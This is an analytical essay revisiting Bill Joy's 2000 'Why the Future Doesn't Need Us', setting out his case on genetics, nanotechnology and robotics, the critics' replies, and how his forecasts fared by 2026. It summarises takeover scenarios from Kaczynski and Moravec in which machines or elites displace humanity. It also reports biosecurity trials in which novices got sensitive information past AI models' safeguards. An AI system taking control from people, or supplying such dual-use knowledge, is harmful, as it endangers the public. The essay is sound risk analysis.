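# Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000) revisited

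## What Joy argued in 2000

*Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* is an essay by the American computer engineer Bill Joy, published in the technology magazine *Wired* in April 2000. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics could drive humans extinct in the twenty-first century, and that people should therefore stop developing the most dangerous parts of them. Critics disputed both the forecast and the remedy. Joy could have been right about the danger and still wrong to think that a society can give up a technology it has good reasons to want.

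Markoff (2000) observed in *The New York Times* that similar warnings had come before, mostly from social critics and from scientists outside the mainstream. Joy was a less likely source. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he wrote the text editor vi and other software that grew into the university's version of the Unix operating system. He then co-founded Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, where he became chief scientist, helped design three families of microprocessors and worked on the programming language Java. He had also co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. He had not turned against his field, and wrote a generally optimistic cover article for the March 6, 2000 issue of *Fortune*. He told Markoff that the article dealt with the short term, whereas the *Wired* essay was about long-term forces that would be harder to control.

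### How the essay came about

Joy dated his unease to the autumn of 1998, when he met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in a hotel bar at a technology conference. Joy was sitting with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, and the other two resumed an argument they had begun on a panel. Kurzweil held that technical progress would speed up and that humans would become robots or merge with them. Searle replied that this couldn't happen because robots could not be conscious. Even if Searle was right, his reply does not address the danger Joy came to fear, since a machine could crowd people out without being conscious. Joy had always thought of intelligent robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone with Kurzweil's record call them a near-term possibility.

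Kurzweil gave Joy part of his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes a future in which humans become nearly immortal by merging with their technology. Joy was most troubled by a passage that Kurzweil quoted without naming its author until the next page. The author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people over 17 years and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. The passage comes from Kaczynski's manifesto, which The Washington Post (1995) printed under duress to try to end the bombings.

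Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists succeed in building machines that do everything better than people can, and considers two cases. In one, people let the machines decide. They accept one machine decision after another because the results are better, without anyone deliberately handing over power or any machine seizing it. Eventually society is too complex for people to run, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the other case, humans keep control, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems. The elite no longer needs anyone else's labor, and it may kill the rest of humanity, let the population dwindle through lower birth rates, or look after people so thoroughly that they become something like domestic animals.

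Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw "some merit in the reasoning". He read the passage as a description of unintended consequences, such as the resistant bacteria bred by the overuse of antibiotics. When the parts of a system interact closely, he argued, a change to one affects others in ways that are hard to predict.

Around the same time he read *Robot*, by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, who used economics to reach a similar conclusion. Moravec compared humans with the marsupials of South America. After the Isthmus of Panama joined the two American continents, placental mammals from the north eliminated almost all of the marsupials within a few thousand years. In a completely free market, Moravec wrote, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space and drive their price beyond human reach. Governments could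 tax those industries and support people in style, perhaps for a long while, but on Joy's reading Moravec expected the robots to succeed us eventually. The Futurist (1999) described the same book more optimistically, as promising "a long, idyllic retirement" from about 2050, with the possibility that humans would live on as pets.

Joy took these passages to his friend Danny Hillis, co-founder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines. Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy could see that Hillis was at peace with the prospect, but Joy himself was not.

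An early version of the argument survives in *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, a talk that Joy gave to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences on October 2, 1999. The danger from small groups is already there. But on machine intelligence Joy said only that people might well create minds superior to their own "within the next century", and he ended by asking for a discussion of what humanity wants to become. Six months later he had a date, 2030, and a proposal. (The talk was very short, which may account for some of the difference.)

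### Why these technologies and not earlier ones

Nathan Myhrvold, then on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Markoff that people have made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there has been technology, usually claiming that the next generation of it is the really different and scary one. Joy's case depends on answering this objection. He argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he called GNR and took to include machine intelligence, share a property that earlier weapons lacked.

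That property is self-replication, the ability to make copies of itself. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered organism or a robot that can build robots may multiply after a single release, without further effort from whoever caused it. Joy knew the pattern from computer networks, where runaway copying at worst takes down a machine or a service. GNR would bring it into the physical world. Genetic engineers already use the cell's own machinery to copy their designs. In genetics, Joy particularly feared a "white plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist, driven mad by the murder of his family, releases a disease that kills selectively. In robotics, he thought it was only a small step from the first intelligent robot to a robot species.

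In nanotechnology, the copying would be done by assemblers, hypothetical molecular machines that build products atom by atom. Joy got the idea from Eric Drexler, whose *Engines of Creation* had delighted him in the 1980s. If assemblers worked, they could make almost anything cheaply, possibly including more assemblers. Drexler had also warned that artificial "bacteria" could outcompete real ones, spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. Specialists called this the gray goo problem, and Joy thought a simple laboratory accident might cause it. He also cited a report that a peptide of just 32 amino acids can catalyze its own synthesis, which suggested to him that self-replication may be more widespread in nature than people had thought, and so harder to control.

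Nuclear weapons required, at least for a time, closely guarded information and effectively unobtainable raw materials, and biological and chemical weapons programs tended to be large. Joy expected that misusing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) would require knowledge but no large facilities or rare materials. He feared that this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" would give lone extremists a power that had belonged to states, and remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

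Governments had built the weapons of the twentieth century largely in their own laboratories for military ends, whereas companies were developing genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) for profit and in competition with one another. Each advance might be small, sensible and useful. Joy acknowledged the benefits, including treatments for most diseases, very cheap solar power and longer lives, but he saw them as part of the problem because they gave people reason to keep developing the technologies. He concluded that individuals or small groups could soon cause mass harm, by accident or on purpose, with techniques that industry had developed for good reasons.

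This reasoning fits an engineered disease closely but the robots less well. In Kaczynski's and Moravec's scenarios, nobody misuses anything, and power ends up with the machines or a small elite, whereas knowledge-enabled mass destruction gives power to anyone with the skill. Joy feared both outcomes and used self-replication to connect them. But Moravec's robots displace people by outcompeting them, and they would presumably do so even if they were built in ordinary factories instead of copying themselves.

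### The dates

Joy gave dates for five of his expectations. The first extends Moore's law, the observation that the performance of computer chips improves exponentially.

| What Joy expected | When | His grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips go on improving at the pace of Moore's law or faster | For another 30 years | Molecular electronics would carry on where silicon reached its limits |
| Machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, in quantity | By 2030 | The continuation of Moore's law |
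| An intelligent robot becomes possible | By 2030 | Computing power at the human level |
| Molecular electronics matures and becomes enormously lucrative | Within the decade | Recent laboratory progress |
| The breakthrough that makes assemblers possible ("quite likely") | Within 20 years | Progress in molecular electronics, and the investment it would attract |

The factor of a million comes from Moore's law. If performance doubles every 18 months, it doubles 20 times in 30 years, and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576.

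Much of the table depends on molecular electronics, in which single molecules serve as circuit elements. Until 1999, Joy had believed that physical limits might halt Moore's law in about 2010, and conversations with physicists had persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work at all, or at least not soon. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics had become practical. Joy extended his computing forecast by about twenty years and again saw the assembler as a real danger.

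Joy also assumed that greater computing power would lead to machine intelligence, but he offered little support for this beyond his judgment that the machines of 2030 would be powerful enough for what Kurzweil and Moravec had in mind. He conceded that his own work on software had never felt like designing an intelligent machine. Moravec was more cautious, and in *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2040 as the date for a robot with human intellectual capabilities.

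Joy cited other people's estimates of the odds of extinction and offered none of his own. The philosopher John Leslie had put the risk at 30 percent or more, and Kurzweil gave humanity a better than even chance of surviving.

### The lesson of the bomb

The longest historical passage in the essay is about the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. Joy saw it as a project that continued after its original reason was gone. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work at Los Alamos, took it on because he feared that Hitler might get the bomb first. Germany's surrender in May 1945 removed that fear, and some of the physicists felt that perhaps the work should stop. Oppenheimer argued for continuing because the United Nations, which was about to be founded, ought to know about atomic weapons beforehand. Joy found this reason strange and thought the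 project more likely continued because of momentum, since the first test was close.

The physicists went ahead with the first atomic bomb test although a calculation by Edward Teller had earlier made them worry that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million. Within a month of the test, the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1946 the United Nations received a plan to place nuclear weapons work under an international agency, but never adopted it. Joy counted the plan as an early attempt at relinquishment. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb in 1949.

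Joy concluded from the Manhattan Project that people find it hard to stop a project that is close to succeeding, even when they have doubts and its original purpose has gone. He thought the position in 2000 was worse in some respects. Profit, habit and global competition, rather than war, were driving work on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), and these pressures had no clear end. The final step might also give less warning. The first atomic test took a large and difficult effort, whereas the breakthrough to self-replication could come as suddenly as the news that scientists had cloned a mammal.

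### Escape, shields and relinquishment

Joy considered two other responses to the danger before he settled on his own. One, which some people were already suggesting, was for humanity to spread into space using self-replicating probes that travel from star to star. If Kurzweil and Moravec were right about the pace of change, this might be necessary by the middle of the century. Joy asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, who would be nearly everyone, and he doubted that the emigrants would leave their problems on Earth. The plan also required self-replicating machines, which he wanted to avoid.

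Joy also considered defense. Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a sort of immune system for the biosphere that would destroy dangerous replicators. Joy objected that immune systems sometimes attack the body they protect, and that nothing could prevent this one from attacking the biosphere. He also rejected shields against genetic engineering and robotics, arguing that these technologies were too powerful to defend against in the time available and that the side effects of developing the defenses would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He did not explain how these shields would cause harm, as he had for Drexler's, so his general claim is less well supported than his objection to Drexler's shield.

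That left relinquishment, by which Joy meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". The proposal is drastic because it restricts knowledge. An arms treaty can forbid a weapon and leave the underlying science alone, but Joy thought that in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics the knowledge was close to being the weapon, so some of it had to stay undiscovered. He did not oppose all genetic engineering, and thought rice with built-in vitamin A was probably a good thing if its developers took proper care. He did not say which knowledge to give up, and wrote that people would understand this only once they had agreed on what they wanted.

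Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, the United States realized that these weapons would take enormous effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then easily copy them, so the country would be safer not developing them. The United States formalized this renunciation in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and extended it to chemical weapons in the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Joy hoped that states would also abolish nuclear weapons and so develop a habit of giving up dangerous technologies. He thought that even a reduction to 100 warheads worldwide would remove the threat of extinction from nuclear weapons.

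Joy admitted that verification would be difficult, and harder the more closely forbidden work resembled legitimate work. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to verify because its military and commercial uses were reasonably distinct and instruments could detect the radioactivity from a test. GNR has no such dividing line, so inspectors would have to examine commercial research on an unprecedented scale, both online and in physical facilities. Companies and individuals would resist the loss of secrecy and privacy, and Joy suggested new protections for intellectual property to make the openness bearable. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a strong code of conduct, like the Hippocratic oath, and to blow the whistle when necessary, even at great personal sacrifice. He was following Hans Bethe, a senior veteran of the Manhattan Project, who had called on all scientists to stop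 working on weapons of mass destruction.

Joy's confidence in the remedy is hard to judge. He called it the only realistic alternative in the essay, but in an interview that March he told Markoff he doubted that anyone could rein in these advances in the commercial world.

*The Washington Post* published Garreau's *From Internet Scientist, a Preview of Extinction* (2000) a day before the magazine went on sale. The article stressed that the alarm came from a man who had invented much of the technology of the information age. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called Joy's piece a "landmark essay" but doubted that the inspections were practical or that a robotic world would arrive within a lifetime. Karin (2000), the head of a national supercomputing partnership, disagreed with most of the analysis but urged other engineers to join the debate. In October,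 at a Carnegie Mellon conference covered in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000), Raj Reddy, the founder of the university's Robotics Institute, said that none of the predictions of Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec would come true, because society would not spend billions of dollars on robots that exceed human abilities.

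## Why critics rejected relinquishment

Many of Joy's critics agreed with him about the danger. Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who called the technologies impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was then writing about how to make AI friendly, called the threats "more or less real" and the remedies unworkable in a mailing list post, *Re: Bill Joy again* (2001). These critics objected to relinquishment because they thought that nobody could enforce it or that it would do more harm than good, and most of them proposed something else.

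### How much to give up

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, saw the dispute as one about how much technology to give up: all of it, as Kaczynski wanted, a whole field such as nanotechnology, or only particular dangerous designs within a field. He took Joy to be asking for whole fields to be given up. He argued that this was impossible because nanotechnology results from a general trend toward smaller devices, which many groups pursue for unrelated reasons, so no one could cancel it like a single project. In support, he quoted Kaczynski's argument that nobody can remove the bad parts of technology and keep the good, since progress in medicine depends on chemistry, physics and computer science. Unlike Kaczynski, however, Kurzweil thought the benefits of technology were worth the risk.

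Broad relinquishment would also mean telling cancer patients that research on bioengineered treatments had stopped because someone might misuse it. Companies and countries that gave up the technologies would lose to competitors that kept them. The work would also continue underground, where only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the expertise.

Joy has a partial answer to the last point. The lone extremists in his essay use techniques that industry has already developed. If industry stopped, they would have to do the research themselves, and few of them could. But a government running a secret program could do that research, so Kurzweil's objection applies much more strongly to states than to individuals. Kurzweil also made the proposal sound broader than it was, but Joy had not specified which knowledge to give up, so the broad reading was hard to rule out.

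Kurzweil's alternative was fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up specific dangerous applications while keeping the field. For example, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded to prepare for nanotechnology, proposed that nanotechnologists refuse to build anything that could replicate itself in a natural environment. Another example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. A machine built this way must get the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so its operators can stop the copying by withholding them. Kurzweil also wanted regulators, police surveillance and technical defenses. He acknowledged that the broadcast architecture is impossible in biology as it stands, because cells carry their own instructions, so his best safeguard does not protect against engineered disease, which both he and Joy expected to arrive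 first.

### The computer virus as a test case

Kurzweil cited the computer virus as evidence that defenses can work. Programmers had developed a kind of immune system against this self-replicating software, which had not existed a few decades earlier and which people had feared would destroy computer networks. Kurzweil put the damage from viruses at much less than a tenth of one percent of the benefit from computers and networks. He expected the objection that computer viruses rarely kill anyone, and thought it helped his case. He argued that because viruses are mostly harmless, more people write them and the response is fairly relaxed, whereas society would respond far more intensely to something lethal.

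The analogy with computer viruses is weak because biological defenses take longer to deploy. A software fix can spread over the same network as the virus, and the owner of an infected computer can disconnect it, wipe it and start again, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and delivered while people are already dying. An intense response helps only if it comes early enough, and Joy doubted that it would. He told Huang (2006), in *How much do we need to know?*, that societies adapt badly to dangers they have no gut-level experience of, such as fast-moving pandemics. Defenses against computer viruses also improved through repeated failures, and the network survived all of them.

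Joy did not even accept that the record on computers was reassuring. In the interview *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (Reiss, 2003), he said it was only luck that nobody had yet released a virus that erased people's disk drives. Kurzweil is probably right that fewer people would release a deadly pathogen than a nuisance program, but one person may be enough if the pathogen spreads by itself.

### What the forecasts left out

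John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher in social and cultural studies at Berkeley, questioned Joy's forecast as well as his remedy in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They compared his essay with predictions from the 1950s that every house would have its own nuclear power plant. Those predictions seemed inescapable to people who looked only at the technology, because reactors were expected to become smaller and cheaper until factories could mass-produce them. But protesters, concerned scientists, regulators, treaties and the frightened neighbors of Three Mile Island and Chernobyl slowed nuclear power to a crawl.

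*Don't Count Society Out* (2001), the longer version of Brown and Duguid's reply, adds the example of the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that household uranium would provide heat and light and said that only "difficulties of detail" remained. As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected about 4,000 American plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100.

Their more recent example was genetically modified crops. The industry seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s. Then consumers boycotted its products, Monsanto suspended research on sterile seeds, and farmers uprooted crops for fear that nobody would buy them. The company that licensed StarLink, a modified corn, earned less than $1 million from it and faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars after the corn contaminated other crops.

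Brown and Duguid thought Joy assumed that the first step toward a robot species or a white plague made all the others easy, which they likened to counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million". They also doubted that self-replication was as independent as he feared, because a replicator needs an environment that supports it and people can change that environment, as they did when they built sewers and tracked infectious diseases. Thomas Malthus had made a similar mistake about human reproduction. By his figures, the population would have grown 256-fold by 2000 and food production only ninefold. Instead, the population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up.

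These examples are also a problem for Kurzweil, because they show that people can slow down a profitable technology. That supports Joy, but the examples are less reassuring about the things he feared most. Neighbors can oppose something as large as a reactor, and shoppers can refuse to buy corn, but nobody can refuse an engineered virus. Some of the opposition to nuclear power also followed accidents, and Joy worried about accidents too big to learn from. Brown and Duguid replied that laboratories watch one another closely, which limits leaks and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. Their argument is stronger for accidents in established laboratories than for a skilled person working alone.

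They dismissed the threat from robots, arguing that machines could not learn in any significant way and had no social life. They cited a 2000 conference at MIT where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace humans on a scale from zero to five and collectively chose zero. Machines can now learn, so this argument is no longer reassuring.

Brown and Duguid opposed complacency. They called warnings like Joy's "self-unfulfilling prophecies" because people who hear them may act in time to prevent the harm. They wanted new institutions as inventive as the technologies, and thought Joy relied too much on individual scientists refusing dangerous work. This criticism understates his essay, which also called for treaties and inspections, though he had worked out those parts least.

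### The price of stopping

Max More, a philosopher who led a group devoted to overcoming human limits through technology, made the moral case against Joy in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which believing in God requires little sacrifice and may win eternal life. Relinquishment would likewise be a good bet if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the risk of extinction, but More thought neither was true. He argued that six billion people would never agree to it, and that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are easier to detect than the technologies Joy feared. If only responsible people gave up these technologies, they would be disarming themselves while everyone else kept them.

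Critics also argued that relinquishment would leave billions of people with diseases that the technologies might cure. Max More described aging and death as a "serial extinction of humanity", which people tolerate only because it happens to one person at a time.

But real extinction would kill all those people and end the search for cures as well, so the moral argument depends heavily on the practical one. If relinquishment did make extinction much less likely, the delay in finding cures could be justified. But More wrote that survival alone was not enough, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved the odds. Most people would probably not go that far. Joy doubted that relinquishment would do so much harm, and told Reiss that clean water would do more against disease than high-tech medicine.

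Max More was more open than Kurzweil about the limits of fine-grained relinquishment. He wrote that reckless developers would refuse even that, so open societies should develop the technologies faster and be ready to defend themselves. Joy thought this kind of arms race was perhaps the greatest risk because it would be very hard to end. More and Joy disagree about whether leading such a race would make a society safer or only spur everyone to continue.

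The physicist Freeman Dyson debated Joy at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2001, after the organizers asked him to take an extreme position to make the debate interesting. He presented his side in The New York Review of Books in February 2003. Dyson accepted the dangers but said that Joy had ignored biologists' record of dealing with them. When scientists learned to splice genes in the 1970s, Maxine Singer and Paul Berg called for a moratorium. Biologists everywhere stopped the experiments for ten months while they worked out rules, which banned the most dangerous experiments. Dyson knew of no serious harm to health from the experiments in the 25 years that followed.

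Joy modeled relinquishment on the American renunciation of biological weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued for it to his neighbor Henry Kissinger, who persuaded President Nixon to end the program in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention that followed and then violated it on a large scale. Dyson still thought the world was better off with the convention because it gives countries legal grounds to act when they discover a weapons program.

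Dyson opposed censorship of research. He borrowed his argument from John Milton, who in 1644 urged the English Parliament not to require books to be licensed before publication. Parliament had reason to fear books, which had helped stir up religious wars. But Milton thought the authorities should act against a book only after it had done harm, because the same material could corrupt readers or improve them. Dyson suggested replacing "book" with "experiment" in Milton's argument.

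Waiting for harm makes little sense if the first harm is a pandemic, and the rules that Dyson admired did ban some experiments in advance, but biologists adopted those rules voluntarily. Dyson really disagreed with Joy about who should decide, and by the end of that year Joy was also saying that scientists should regulate themselves.

### Speeding up the defenses

Kurzweil and More both wanted better defenses. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this into a general policy called differential technological development, speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones instead of halting a field. The order in which technologies arrive matters because, for example, a fast way of making vaccines is much more useful if it exists before somebody can design a plague.

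In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) recommended better disease monitoring, stockpiles of antidotes and quarantine rehearsals, which he thought would probably pay for themselves even if extinction were not a concern. He thought the world might also need a coordinated strategy to prevent nanotechnology arms races. As a rule of thumb, he proposed maximizing the probability of avoiding an existential disaster. Dyson had described Joy's position as precautionary, meaning that it prohibits anything that adds to the risk of a major disaster, whatever the downsides of the prohibition. Bostrom's rule instead requires weighing the risks of acting against the risks of not acting, so a ban that also held back the defenses might fail the test.

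Unlike a ban, this policy doesn't need everyone's agreement, since one country can improve its vaccines alone. But protective and dangerous research often overlap. Joy told Huang that if everyone could get the tools for making antiviral drugs and broad cures, those tools would also help people with bad intentions. This overlap is a serious problem for some laboratory research, but much less of one for monitoring or stockpiles.

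John McGinnis applied similar thinking to AI in his law review essay *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that governments should support "friendly" AI (AI that will not endanger humans) because they could not verify a ban on work toward general AI. The same research has civilian and military uses, and it is easy to hide. Since AI is central to military power, he wrote, a ban would "empower the worst nations on earth". He also expected little from Joy's oath for scientists, because governments could pressure them, profits could tempt them, and they often could not know which work would prove harmful. He also argued that AI would help people analyze the risks of other technologies.

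A government has to check only the projects it pays for if it funds friendly AI, but it has to check everybody if it enforces a ban. However, funding friendly AI does not stop others from building dangerous AI, and the military competition that would undermine a ban also gives countries a reason to neglect safety. McGinnis limited his claim about bans to the technology and politics of the time. His claim would be weaker if advanced AI needed large facilities that inspectors could find.

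### What Joy came to think

Joy soon made his proposals more specific in a *Washington Post* article that Dyson quoted. Joy repeated his call for an oath and proposed an international body to publicly examine new dangers, as well as compulsory insurance to make companies pay for the harm they caused. Under his plan, knowledge too dangerous for commercial use would come under international control, and people would relinquish only the most dangerous knowledge altogether. This was much closer to Kurzweil's position than the essay had seemed.

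In 2003 Joy told Reiss that he stood by everything in the essay and that few of the criticisms had been well considered. He had written two book manuscripts but published neither. He thought people no longer needed the first, which was a wake-up call, and he wasn't satisfied with the remedies he offered in the second. He spoke of giving "the good guys a head start", which is roughly what Bostrom had recommended.

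In 2005, Joy and Kurzweil agreed on a case. Scientists had reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people, and the US government had put its full genome in a public database. In *A recipe for destruction*, a *New York Times* article, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) called the publication "extremely foolish". They wrote that an atomic bomb in a city might kill a million people, while a virus like this could kill tens of millions and required no rare materials to make. They said someone could add the eight published genes to an ordinary flu virus. Supporters of publication said the data would help scientists defend against future pandemics. Kurzweil and Joy answered that researchers could publish particular findings, such as an important mutation, and share the full sequence only with people who gave security assurances.

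Both men had changed their positions. Kurzweil was now asking for limits on knowledge itself, though only on a small and specific piece of it. Joy had dismissed defenses in 2000 as too slow and too dangerous, but he now joined Kurzweil in calling for a new Manhattan Project to develop defenses against viruses. They admitted it was probably too late to withdraw the genome.

By 2006 Joy was helping to pay for such defenses. His venture capital firm had raised $200 million for work on pandemics, including antivirals, rapid tests and vaccines that could be made quickly. He told Huang that he did not expect humans to go extinct this century, "though we could make a pretty big mess". He still wanted to restrict some information, and he preferred insurance to regulation. Insurers would price the risk of catastrophe, and companies would withdraw whatever became too expensive. But according to a footnote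 in Joy's essay, no developer could cover the cost of destroying the biosphere, so in theory nobody liable for it should develop nanotechnology at all. Requiring full insurance against the worst risks would therefore have the same effect as relinquishment.

Later Joy turned to clean energy. *Is the savior battery nigh?* (Zimmermann, 2017) reported that Joy was putting much of his time and a lot of money into Ionic Materials, a company developing batteries with a solid polymer in place of the usual liquid. In 2003 he had asked Reiss what everyone was in such a hurry for, but in a later interview with Nathan Gardels, editor of *The WorldPost*, he wanted cheaper batteries as fast as possible because of climate change and said there was "no time to waste".

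## Which predictions held up

Two of Joy's five dated forecasts, both about nanotechnology, have come due, and both were wrong. The other three run to 2030, and whether they are on track depends partly on how we define "computing power" and "robot". The table also includes the engineered plague, which Joy feared but gave no date for.

| Forecast | Joy's date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
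| Molecular electronics matures and becomes enormously lucrative | By about 2010 | Did not happen |
| A breakthrough makes assemblers possible | By about 2020 | Did not happen |
| Chips keep to the pace of Moore's law or beat it | Until 2030 | Behind at standard precision, ahead on some AI arithmetic |
| Machines a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000 | 2030 | About 26,000 times for a consumer graphics chip; over 500,000 times for a data-center chip at lower precision |
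| An intelligent robot becomes possible | 2030 | Open: the software is far ahead of the bodies |
| Someone releases an engineered plague | None | No known case |

### Nanotechnology

Nobody has built an assembler, self-replicating or otherwise. Joy's date was no more extreme than those of the people he had read. According to the forum post *Drexler's nanotech forecast*, Drexler predicted in 1986 that assemblers would arrive in 30 years. In *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, Kurzweil (2003) still expected molecular assembly to be helping fight poverty and disease by the 2020s.

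One explanation is that assemblers cannot work. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which Drexler debated this with Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University. Smalley had earlier raised what he called the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems. He argued that to put one atom in place, a machine would also have to control the atoms around it, which would take several tiny fingers. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too thick to fit into the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them.

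Drexler replied that his assemblers had no such fingers. They would hold whole reactive molecules in position so that they reacted, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in a cell. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make nothing that is unstable in water, and that biology has never produced a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If Drexler had in mind a chemistry that was as precise as an enzyme's but needed no water, Smalley asked what it was.

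In his second letter, Drexler moved away from biology. He described a desktop factory in which computers, conveyors and positioning devices bring molecules together only where a reaction should happen, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, and that such a machine could reliably make very few things.

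Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself, so nobody can rule out replicators in general. Smalley was attacking a narrower idea, a dry machine that can build almost anything. Drexler had calculations and a book of designs to support that idea, but no working example. The New Atlantis (2004) defended Drexler by arguing that no one had sustained a scientific case against him. This seems to put the burden of proof on the wrong side, since nobody has built the machine.

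The 23 years since the exchange are consistent with Smalley's view but don't prove it, because Drexler had written that molecular manufacturing would require a planned engineering effort rather than uncoordinated science projects, and no government is known to have paid for one.

The United States started a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. According to The New Atlantis, lawmakers thought they were investing in something like Drexler's vision, while the industry had much more modest aims. The products that followed came mostly from materials science. Pethokoukis's April 2024 retrospective, *'Why the Future Doesn't Need Us,' a quarter century later*, lists waterproof fabrics, scratch-resistant coatings and engine lubricants. He suggests that the dangers Joy described may be why the initiative never pursued Drexler's program. If so, this was a limited form of the relinquishment Joy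 wanted, and it happened without a treaty or inspections.

There is some evidence that people who wanted money for nanotechnology had a motive to keep away from assemblers. Smalley, a leading promoter of the national program, believed that talk of danger threatened public support for it, and Baum named Joy's essay as one of two notable examples of that talk. Smalley also told Drexler that nearly half of the 30 school essays he had read as a judge assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and that most of the writers were deeply worried about them.

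But the fact that officials had a motive to avoid Drexler's program doesn't show that they acted on it. President Clinton announced the initiative in January 2000, three months before the essay appeared, and an official who accepted Smalley's chemical objections already had enough reason to spend the money elsewhere. Fear could also have favored funding, since Drexler argued that the potential for abuse made vigorous American research imperative. *Drexler's nanotech forecast* asks why the military never funded assemblers, and danger alone is a poor answer, because armed forces often pay for dangerous things. Joy's essay probably made Drexler's program a little harder to defend, but doubts about whether it would work seem to be the larger reason the money went elsewhere.

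Drexler gave up much of the gray goo scenario. He told Smalley that his factories could build more factories but would contain no "swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In a 2004 paper with Chris Phoenix, he argued that free-living replicators were needlessly complex and inefficient for manufacturing, and that year he said he wished he had never used the term "gray goo". This change in his position weakens Joy's case more than the missed date does. Joy had feared a simple laboratory accident, but a machine that stays on a desk and needs prepared materials cannot consume the biosphere by accident. Somebody might still build a roaming replicator on purpose, if one is possible at all.

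### Genetics

Nobody is known to have released an engineered plague. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, and a laboratory accident is one proposed explanation, but American intelligence agencies judged that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon. Since Joy gave no date, the absence of such a plague does not refute him. His claim that knowledge alone would be enough to cause mass harm is easier to test.

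The tools have spread. Synthetic genes cost dollars per letter of DNA around 2000 and less than ten cents now, and CRISPR, a gene-editing method from 2012, is routine in ordinary laboratories. Joy did not foresee that AI systems would supply the knowledge. Companies and biosecurity researchers now run trials to measure how much these systems help untrained people.

The largest public trial in a real laboratory found that AI gave novices little help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt tasks that together model the making of a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.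 The AI group did get further through the tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may not have helped at all. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

A later look at the records makes this less reassuring. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice about a planning step that needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but only 29 had entered the laboratory with a workable plan. Of those, 12 succeeded at the task, a success rate of 41 percent at the hands-on part, where the earlier count implied 21 percent. The models of 2026 no longer make several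 of the same mistakes, but until someone repeats the trial, we can only guess whether they would also help more novices finish.

AI already helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, since the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Anthropic's own trials with novices had produced similar results and contributed to its 2025 decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. However, earlier studies of this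 kind were very small, with around ten people.

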